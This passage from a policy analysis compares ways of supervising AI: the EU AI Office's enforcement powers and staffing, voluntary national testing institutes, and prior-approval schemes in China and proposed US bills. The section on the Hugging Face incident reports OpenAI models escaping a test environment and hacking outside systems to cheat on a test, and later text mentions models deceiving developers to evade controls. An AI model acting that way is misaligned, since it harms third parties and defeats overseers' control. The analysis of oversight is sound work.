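The American developer controls both the model and the chatbot. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the cause may lie in the model's training or in the instructions and filters added later, and the Office can examine both in one case. The start-up controls only what it added to the model. A national authority can check that and ask the Office for information about the model if necessary.

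Small changes in the example can change the supervisor:

| AI system | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| The start-up's chatbot on the same model | National authorities |
| The start-up's chatbot after the developer buys the start-up | AI Office |
| The start-up's chatbot as part of a very large online platform | AI Office |
| The developer's own safety system for a power grid | National authorities |

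Ownership is a clear test but a weak guide to risk. Both chatbots could give a teenager the same harmful advice, and the start-up's could have more users. The two supervisors might also disagree about how clearly a chatbot must identify itself as a machine. The alternative, giving the Office every system built on a general-purpose model, would overload it and waste the expertise that national authorities are building.

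The Office's exclusive role also usually covers only the provider. If a supermarket chain uses the American developer's chatbot to answer customers, national authorities supervise how the supermarket uses it.

### What national authorities keep

National authorities must help the Office with inspections and can call in the police if a company obstructs the Office's officials. They can also investigate on the Office's behalf or lend it their experts. If an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

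Before the Office bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on a national market, it must notify that country's authority. The authority can object but cannot veto the measure.

A national authority that suspects a breach can't open its own case against a provider the Office supervises. It can send the Office a reasoned request through the single point of contact. The request must set out the facts and name the company and the rules it may have broken. The Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it declines. If it takes the case, it must report major developments, but it has no deadline for finishing.

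### Assessments on the Commission's behalf

The Office is also responsible for some checks before sale. If a high-risk system under its supervision needs an outside conformity assessment, the provider applies to the Commission. The Commission must assign the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly.

This will probably affect few systems at first, because few need a notified body and national supervisors remain responsible for most AI in regulated products. A typical case would be a model developer selling its own face recognition system before suitable standards exist.

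If the Commission chooses the notified body, a provider can't shop around for a lenient one. The provider still pays the body directly, but a body that hopes for more such work has a reason to satisfy the Commission too. However, one office is then responsible for checks both before and after sale, as in Cyprus.

### Whether the Office has enough people

The most obvious objection is that the Office is short of staff. Five days before the powers over models took effect, the unit that evaluates them had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June, Agence Europe had put the whole Office at 140 people, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

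The Commission responded by announcing 38 additional staff on 31 July. In 2025 it had estimated that supervising AI systems would require 53 posts, of which it could fill 15 internally, leaving the same number of new posts, 38. If these are the same posts, they will do little to reduce the workload of the people who evaluate models.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that 71 people worked in the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models. The Commission expected about 40 more posts there in 2027, some of which may be among the 38. If it fills them all, the two units will have about 110 people by the time the high-risk rules for hiring tools begin.

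The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the Office, but leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget negotiations. A recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, whereas the posts Politis describes are contract positions. People who can test advanced models can earn far more at the companies they would supervise, so temporary contracts may make them harder to keep.

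The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) cites outside help from the scientific panel and the Office's lead scientific adviser, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, but neither adds to the staff who do the daily work.

### Distance and politics

An office in Brussels may also miss harm that is obvious locally. Suppose the hiring tool in the Finnish case, which marked applicants down for parental leave, had been made by the developer of its language model. The Finnish authority couldn't ban the tool and might wait four months just to learn whether the Office would take the case.

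The Office has ways to reduce this distance. A Finnish trade union could use the Office's complaint tool without going through the national authority, and the Office could ask Finnish officials to investigate on its behalf. In their joint opinion on the draft, the EU's data protection bodies welcomed the duty to cooperate but also called for a clear role for national data protection authorities, according to Mondaq.

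The third objection is that the Office is part of the Commission, a political executive. The Commission promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where President Trump has objected to large European fines on American companies. The Commission might avoid penalizing a developer to protect a trade deal, or people might suspect it of doing so.

The European Commission told member states that it already enforces competition law and other digital laws without a separate agency. It also argued that the Act's independence requirements for national market surveillance authorities don't bind the AI Office, because the Office has the powers of such an authority but isn't one. That may be legally correct, but it doesn't address the concern about political influence. The competition law argument is better, since the Commission has long fined powerful companies under that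 law. But while the Court of Justice can correct an unfair fine, it can do much less if the Commission quietly decides not to open a case.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found supervision very cooperative until then. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

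Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. The Commission didn't name the companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, explained that it hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. The two units had 71 people, only about two for each company the Office questioned, and those people had other work too.

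### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a closed environment where the company was testing its models' hacking skills. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reported that they did this to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing.

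The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It isn't clear whether these requests were among those sent in August.

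*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company can argue that the Act does not cover a model that escapes from a test. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks that stem from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. The case for applying the Act is therefore stronger if the model was already on sale than if it existed only inside the company.

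The duty to report incidents is uncertain for similar reasons. OpenAI filed a serious incident report about Hugging Face, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act did require this report but may not require reports of future incidents.

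A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and said the Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The Office's response to the Hugging Face incident supports part of the Commission's case. A single supervisor could question both developers without waiting for 27 authorities to agree, and it asked for more than the companies had chosen to disclose. But the Office wrote to them only after the break-ins, and its public steps so far are talks and requests for information. If it tries to impose a fine, the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the Act applies inside a developer's test environment.

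### Draft rules for its investigations

The Commission has also drafted rules for the Office's proceedings against providers and deployers of AI systems. They cover a company's access to the case file and the five-year time limits for imposing and collecting penalties. In its November 2026 *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute broadly supported these rules but asked for equal treatment on procedural deadlines and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

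That protection matters to firms such as the start-up in Vilnius. The start-up may be the first to notice a fault in the American developer's products, but its own chatbot depends on the developer's model. If the developer could identify the start-up from the case file, the start-up might not report the fault.

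## The case for expert institutes that test but cannot forbid

The AI Office can order a developer to open its model for inspection. The British and American institutes need the developer's consent, and the developer decides what to do about their findings. Supporters consider this lack of power an advantage, because companies may show more to a tester that can't punish them.

### Why a developer might show an institute more

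Suppose a company discovers, two months before launch, that its new model gives unusually good advice on growing dangerous bacteria. Few of its staff have handled a pathogen, so it can't tell how serious the problem is. If it shows the model to a regulator, it hands over evidence that could delay the launch or lead to a fine, and its lawyers will want to read every answer first. An institute with no power to fine the company or stop the launch can bring in biologists with security clearance, tell the company how serious the problem is, and help fix it before the launch.

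An institute can also raise concerns earlier than a regulator, which needs firm evidence before it issues an order because it must expect to defend that order in court. The institute can, for example, report a suspicion after three days and withdraw it after five.

Events give this argument some support. The British and American institutes were already testing unreleased models in late 2024, when the AI Office could not yet enforce anything against model providers. But nobody knows whether the same companies would have refused a regulator who asked. Now that the AI Office can insist on access, it may become possible to compare what a company shows the institutes with what it shows the AI Office.

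The other main argument is that institutes can adapt faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. An institute can replace a test that every model now passes with a harder one within weeks. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of legislation but a weaker reason to deny testers legal powers, since a law can guarantee them access to models and let them choose the methods, much as the AI Act does for the AI Office.

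### Britain's AI Security Institute

British ministers created the country's institute without an act of Parliament, so they can change its mission with an announcement. When they renamed it in February 2025, they told it to concentrate on security threats, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and criminals' use of AI, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. A hiring tool that disadvantages women is therefore a matter for Britain's equality regulator, even if the tool uses an advanced model.

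It is unclear which department the institute belongs to. Its website still placed it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) at the end of November 2026, when it published a letter from its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But the website may be out of date, because the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and not DSIT, was among the bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an October press release about the institute's work.

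The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing first-rate technical people into government.

Since February 2025 the British government has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreements make it easier to arrange tests, but they don't give the institute an enforceable right to see the next model. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government.

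### The American centre and its three names

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was called CAISSI by October 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explained that the last two letters stand for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The centre therefore still covers AI in general.

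The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the centre to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre's international work should also "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

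Like its British counterpart, the centre began without a law of its own. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish it by statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can far more easily rename, redirect or close the centre.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government dismissed a new director within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head.

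In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to its science adviser and its cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By November, former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

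Five developers have testing agreements with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced evaluations before release and joint research. By then the centre had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson called them "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

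A second route to testing opened in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also called Executive Order 14409, directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for *covered frontier models*, meaning models whose hacking capabilities exceed a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

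The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply with the order. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that is good at biology but bad at breaking into computers falls outside the framework, though CAISSI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

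### One evaluation, from access to publication

Suppose the company with the bacteria problem takes its model to an institute. They first agree on which version the institute gets, for how long, who may see it, and what the testers may tell others. A finished chatbot refuses most questions about pathogens, so a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The institute will therefore also want a version that doesn't refuse. The company fears leaks and theft, which the American order addresses with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk.

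Next, the institute chooses what to test, because it can't test everything in a few weeks. France's institute recommends starting from the decision that the test should inform, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Here the company must decide whether its safeguards are good enough for launch. If no result could change that decision, the test has little point. The French institute also advises beginning with quick, light tests and going deeper only where they find something. When the British and American institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they picked four subjects: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

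Automated tests are the cheapest to repeat. Software gives the model hundreds of questions or tasks and marks the results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry tests made in partnership with CAISSI to help government agencies judge a model's risk. To test hacking, the institute can give the model a computer and record whether it breaks into a practice network.

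A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers gave it a broken tool or a confusing instruction. Good testers therefore read the logs of failed attempts. They also try different instructions and tools to get the best performance the model can give, which specialists call *capability elicitation*. The first guidance document from the institutes' international network covers both practices, along with the settings that testers must keep the same to compare two models.

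Low-budget tests can also make a model look safer than it is, as the British institute warned in July 2026 (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). If a model breaks into the practice network in one attempt out of ten, a tester who runs a single attempt will probably see it fail. In 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and a patient criminal can make that many. This is one reason the British institute's access to large computers matters.

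Experts then look for what the automated tests missed. Biologists judge whether the model's answers would help in a real laboratory, and security researchers try to trick it into answering questions it should refuse. They may also test the model as part of a larger system, since a model that seems harmless in a chat window can do more once it can search the web and run software. Singapore's institute has published advice on building realistic tests for such systems.

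The experts may also measure *uplift*, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. One method is to give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Suppose 12 of 40 biology students plan an experiment correctly with the model and 10 of 40 do so without it. That difference could easily be chance, so the institute would need many more volunteers to draw a useful conclusion. Methods are still developing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027.

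The institute reports to the company before launch. It might conclude that the model helps trained biologists but not beginners, and that one trick bypasses the model's refusals in most attempts. The company can then repair the safeguards and ask the institute to test them again, or launch the model unchanged.

How much to tell the public is a separate decision. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should disclose what they tested and how, but withhold details that could cause harm, such as questions about biological weapons or ways to defeat safeguards. Another reason to withhold test questions is that developers may train their next model on pages that contain them, and the model may then score well by memorising the answers.

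### INESIA, a French institute made from existing bodies

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It didn't create a new legal entity, but joined four existing bodies:

- **ANSSI**, the national cybersecurity agency
- **Inria**, the national research institute for computer science
- **LNE**, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
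- **PEReN**, a government service that provides technical expertise to digital regulators

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, leads INESIA together with the Directorate General for Enterprise in the economics ministry. The first is responsible for protecting the country and the second for helping its companies grow. They could disagree about a French model that is commercially promising but easy to misuse.

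According to LNE (2025), INESIA has three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The third makes it more useful to a market inspector than an institute that deals only with security threats. But INESIA isn't a market surveillance authority. If a French inspector suspected that a hiring tool was biased, INESIA's members could design and run the test, but the inspector would have to issue any order against the tool.

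LNE contributes the most experience with ordinary AI products. By early 2025 it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems over more than 15 years. It also offers its services to companies preparing for the AI Act, so an inspector who needs a test from LNE would have to make sure it hadn't already worked for the company under investigation.

### Five more institutes, and one with a law behind it

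None of the institutes in the table can ban a model or fine its developer. They differ more in where their governments put them.

| Country | Host | Legal basis | What the institute can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency | Government decision, 2024 | Develop tests and guidance |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which the state funds | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | Test, research and help companies comply |
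| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | Research and test |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | Government decision, 2024 | Research, test and fund outside research |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision, 2025 | Test, and advise ministers and regulators |

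A university can hire researchers more freely than a ministry, but it is further from the officials who might act on a finding. Australia instead put its institute inside a department, with A$29.9 million to set it up. Canada's institute (CAISI, also the abbreviation of the American body's former name) started with C$50 million for five years, and part of its research is done outside its department. These are small sums for testing models that cost far more to develop, so cooperation is attractive. Britain and Australia made an agreement on AI security risks in May 2026, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026).

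South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 and gained a legal basis when the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the minister of science and ICT to operate an institute for AI safety. Its tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods, working on standards, cooperating with other countries and helping companies meet the safety duties in Article 32.

Those duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only very large models reach. The company must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and be ready to deal with accidents. It reports the results to the ministry.

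The ministry also keeps the enforcement powers. Under Article 40 it can demand documents, send officials into a company's offices, and order the company to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model, so the pressure to comply will have to come mostly from the order itself and the publicity around it.

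The Korean law protects the institute's mission better than a ministerial decision would, because parliament would have to amend Article 12 to remove a task. It protects the institute's existence less well, since the minister "may" operate one but doesn't have to. The law also complicates the argument about openness, because a Korean developer that shows the institute a dangerous model is showing it to people who work for the minister, who can order corrections.

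### Refusals, secrecy and dependence

The obvious objection is that companies can refuse to have their models tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute first, and for a time the Trump administration asked American developers to withhold early access from Britain. The institute's whole way of working depends on seeing models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri believe it is under threat.

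Defenders can answer that cooperation has recovered, since the British institute was evaluating the latest models again by October 2026. But it regained access partly because another government changed its mind, which Britain can't count on next time. Defenders can also say that an institute doesn't always need permission to test a model. NIST lists an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download. Such a test comes after release, however, when people may already be misusing the model.

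A country could give its institute a legal right to see models before release without giving it any power over the release. Companies would then gain nothing by refusing to take part, and the institute still could not fine them. However, they might start handing over only what the law required.

Secrecy is a more serious problem in the United States than in Britain. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why. That same month the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary testing framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps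 details under wraps*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards would help the next attacker. But the Canadian advice shows that this reason is narrow. It justifies withholding the dangerous questions and the successful tricks, but not the fact that a test took place or its general result. ABC News contrasted the centre with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Car buyers can use those results, but someone choosing an AI model for a hospital gets no such help from a report that only the developer and a few officials have read.

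The institutes also depend on the companies they test for access to models. Governments pay for the institutes, so a company can't take its fees to a more lenient tester, as it could with notified bodies. But after an embarrassing report, it can offer less time with its next model, or an inferior version. Testers who know this may soften their language without anyone asking them to. Outsiders would find this difficult to detect, especially if the reports stay private.

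In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a partial remedy. The think tank objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models exceed it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It wants existing government-funded research centres to act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would add some delay, and the centres would still see only the models that developers chose to submit.

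Finally, a developer can ignore the institute's warnings. Defenders reply that few companies would want to launch a model after a written warning from government scientists, because the warning could come up in court if the model later hurt someone. This pressure exists only if the warning can become public. In Britain a minister can still do little more than appeal to developers, as Narayan did in October: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

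## The case for government approval before release

When an institute warns about a model, the developer still decides whether to release it. Supporters of prior approval want a public body to make that decision for the most dangerous models, because a recall can't undo every kind of harm.

Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and a week later researchers find that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. By then people have saved 50,000 copies. An authority can order the developer to take the model down, but it can't recall those copies the way it could recall surgical robots. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, but users keep whatever they learned from it that week.

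Medicine offers a similar lesson. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety too weak. Countries that had allowed its sale learned only later that it harmed unborn children, more than 10,000 of them worldwide.

A milder bill from July 2026 would make companies build a "kill switch" into their AI models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown would stop a model on the developer's servers, but only after someone had noticed the danger, and it probably wouldn't stop the 50,000 copies.

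### Licences and vetoes

In the EU, a provider or a notified body usually decides whether a high-risk system may go on sale, and general-purpose models need no approval. The AI Office can restrict a model, but normally does so after release. A developer can launch a model that did badly in voluntary testing. Prior approval makes it illegal to launch any model without permission, even one that turns out to be harmless.

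A government can design this power as a licence or as a veto. A licence means that nobody may release a model until the agency agrees, while a veto lets a developer go ahead unless the agency objects. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff. If developers submit ten models and the agency can test only six, the other four must wait under a licence but can be released untested under a veto.

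American drug law once let a new drug go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected within a time limit. Under that rule, Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer assigned to thalidomide, had to keep asking for more data to delay its sale. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the agency's approval before a new drug could be sold.

### China's filing system

China already checks many AI services before launch. Its main legal text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued it with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and do not apply to companies that use a model only internally.

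Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Under rules from 2018, the phrase covers forums, chat groups, live streams and other services that let the public express opinions or that can mobilise people to act. A public chatbot normally counts, but a tool that summarises a factory's maintenance records for its engineers doesn't.

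Chinese authorities treat filing as a condition for launching a public generative AI service. The provider sends its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews it and passes it to the national CAC for a decision. Officials can also test the service. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration. Ordinary recommendation algorithms have a separate filing, which is a notice due within ten working days after the service starts.

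In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, which sets out what to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider can run the tests itself or hire an assessor.

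| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last row stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

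TC260-003 also urges providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these dangers. China's system therefore shows that a state can check hundreds of services before launch, but it is much weaker evidence that a state can recognise a model that would help a beginner make a virus.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It can still inspect a service after launch and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. In serious cases, the authorities can suspend the service.

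### Three American bills

The United States has no law that requires approval for AI models, but a bill in the 2023–2024 Congress proposed an AI Safety Review Office. By early December 2026 there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body in the Commerce Department | New regulator; in the July version, an Under Secretary for AI Security | New regulator | The existing testing centre sets limits, the Commerce Secretary can block |
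| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What triggers an evaluation | In the July version, duties began at 10²⁶ training operations | Planned release of an advanced model | Planned use inside the company or release |
| Power to block | Veto | Licence | Binding standards and a veto |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
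| Start | In the July version, main rules due within 180 days | No date reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four other members of the House, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a new Under Secretary would license and oversee the independent organisations that examine developers. Developers would have to report critical incidents, including the theft of a model, a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

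Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* noted that the July bill let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. Trahan's revised version keeps the power to block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. That practice is officially voluntary, so their view depends on a judgement about how much pressure developers already feel.

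The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally. A check made only at release would come too late to prevent accidents like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing. The draft would also let the American testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

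The draft's 18-month wait is its biggest weakness. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would fill part of the gap, but the Commerce Secretary might have to use it without the evaluations that the rest of the law is meant to provide.

All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which is a recent change. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework so far but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so many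 state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September combined a power to block unsafe models with the same kind of override.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their proposals.

#### What would change for the American centre

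The SAFE AI Act would change the centre most, turning it from a body that does voluntary testing into a regulator with staff inside the companies. The centre's present budget of $10 million would be small for that role. Divided among the five developers with testing agreements, it comes to $2 million each, with nothing left for writing standards.

Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, independent organisations would do the required testing and a new regulator would oversee them. The centre could still run its own tests and develop methods, but it would probably matter less to a developer than the office that can block a release. The Great American AI Act would have written the centre into law while leaving its guidance voluntary.

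A new office also has to be established before it can act. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the July bill created the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and gave that person 180 days to set up the main rules.

### Delay and staff

Requiring approval before release delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. A hospital might get a better tool for finding tumours months late, while a foreign competitor outside the system wouldn't have to wait. The FDA aims to decide on standard drug applications in ten months and urgent ones in six, and an AI model could be obsolete after a wait that long.

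Supporters reply that only a few models would need approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading laboratories and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Evaluators already working inside a company could also start testing before the model is finished. But the institute warns that a check before release is effective only to the extent that the testing agency has the people and tools to keep up.

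The history of drug approval supports both sides. Around 1990 the FDA often took two years or more to review a drug. Reviews became much faster after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Much of the delay therefore came from a lack of staff. China's filings show that checks before launch don't have to stop an industry, though the total leaves out companies that gave up or made their product worse to pass.

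### Large companies and their influence

Requiring approval can protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, because it burdens smaller competitors more. If approval costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. The large company may decide that the fee is worth paying to reduce competition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once argued for licensing powerful models.

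Large developers also help write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

Lawmakers can spare small firms by setting a high threshold. The Great American AI Act applied some duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. Preventing AI companies from influencing the rules is harder. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer and safety groups in asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards and to require independent evaluation.

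The Boeing 737 MAX shows why testers should be independent of the companies they assess. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and weak oversight. The closest parallel in AI would be a FRONTIER or MONITOR system in which developers chose and paid their testers. The SAFE AI Act avoids that conflict of interest, although officials who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems the way its staff do.

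### Political use

An official who can withhold permission can punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will, so a developer that had criticised the president might suspect that its model's approval was being delayed in retaliation.

China shows most clearly how a government can use approval to control speech and put pressure on an industry. The first group of risks in its AI tests is political, so a chatbot that answered freely about the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square would have little chance of passing. China also stopped licensing new video games for about nine months in 2018, and again from July 2021 to April 2022.

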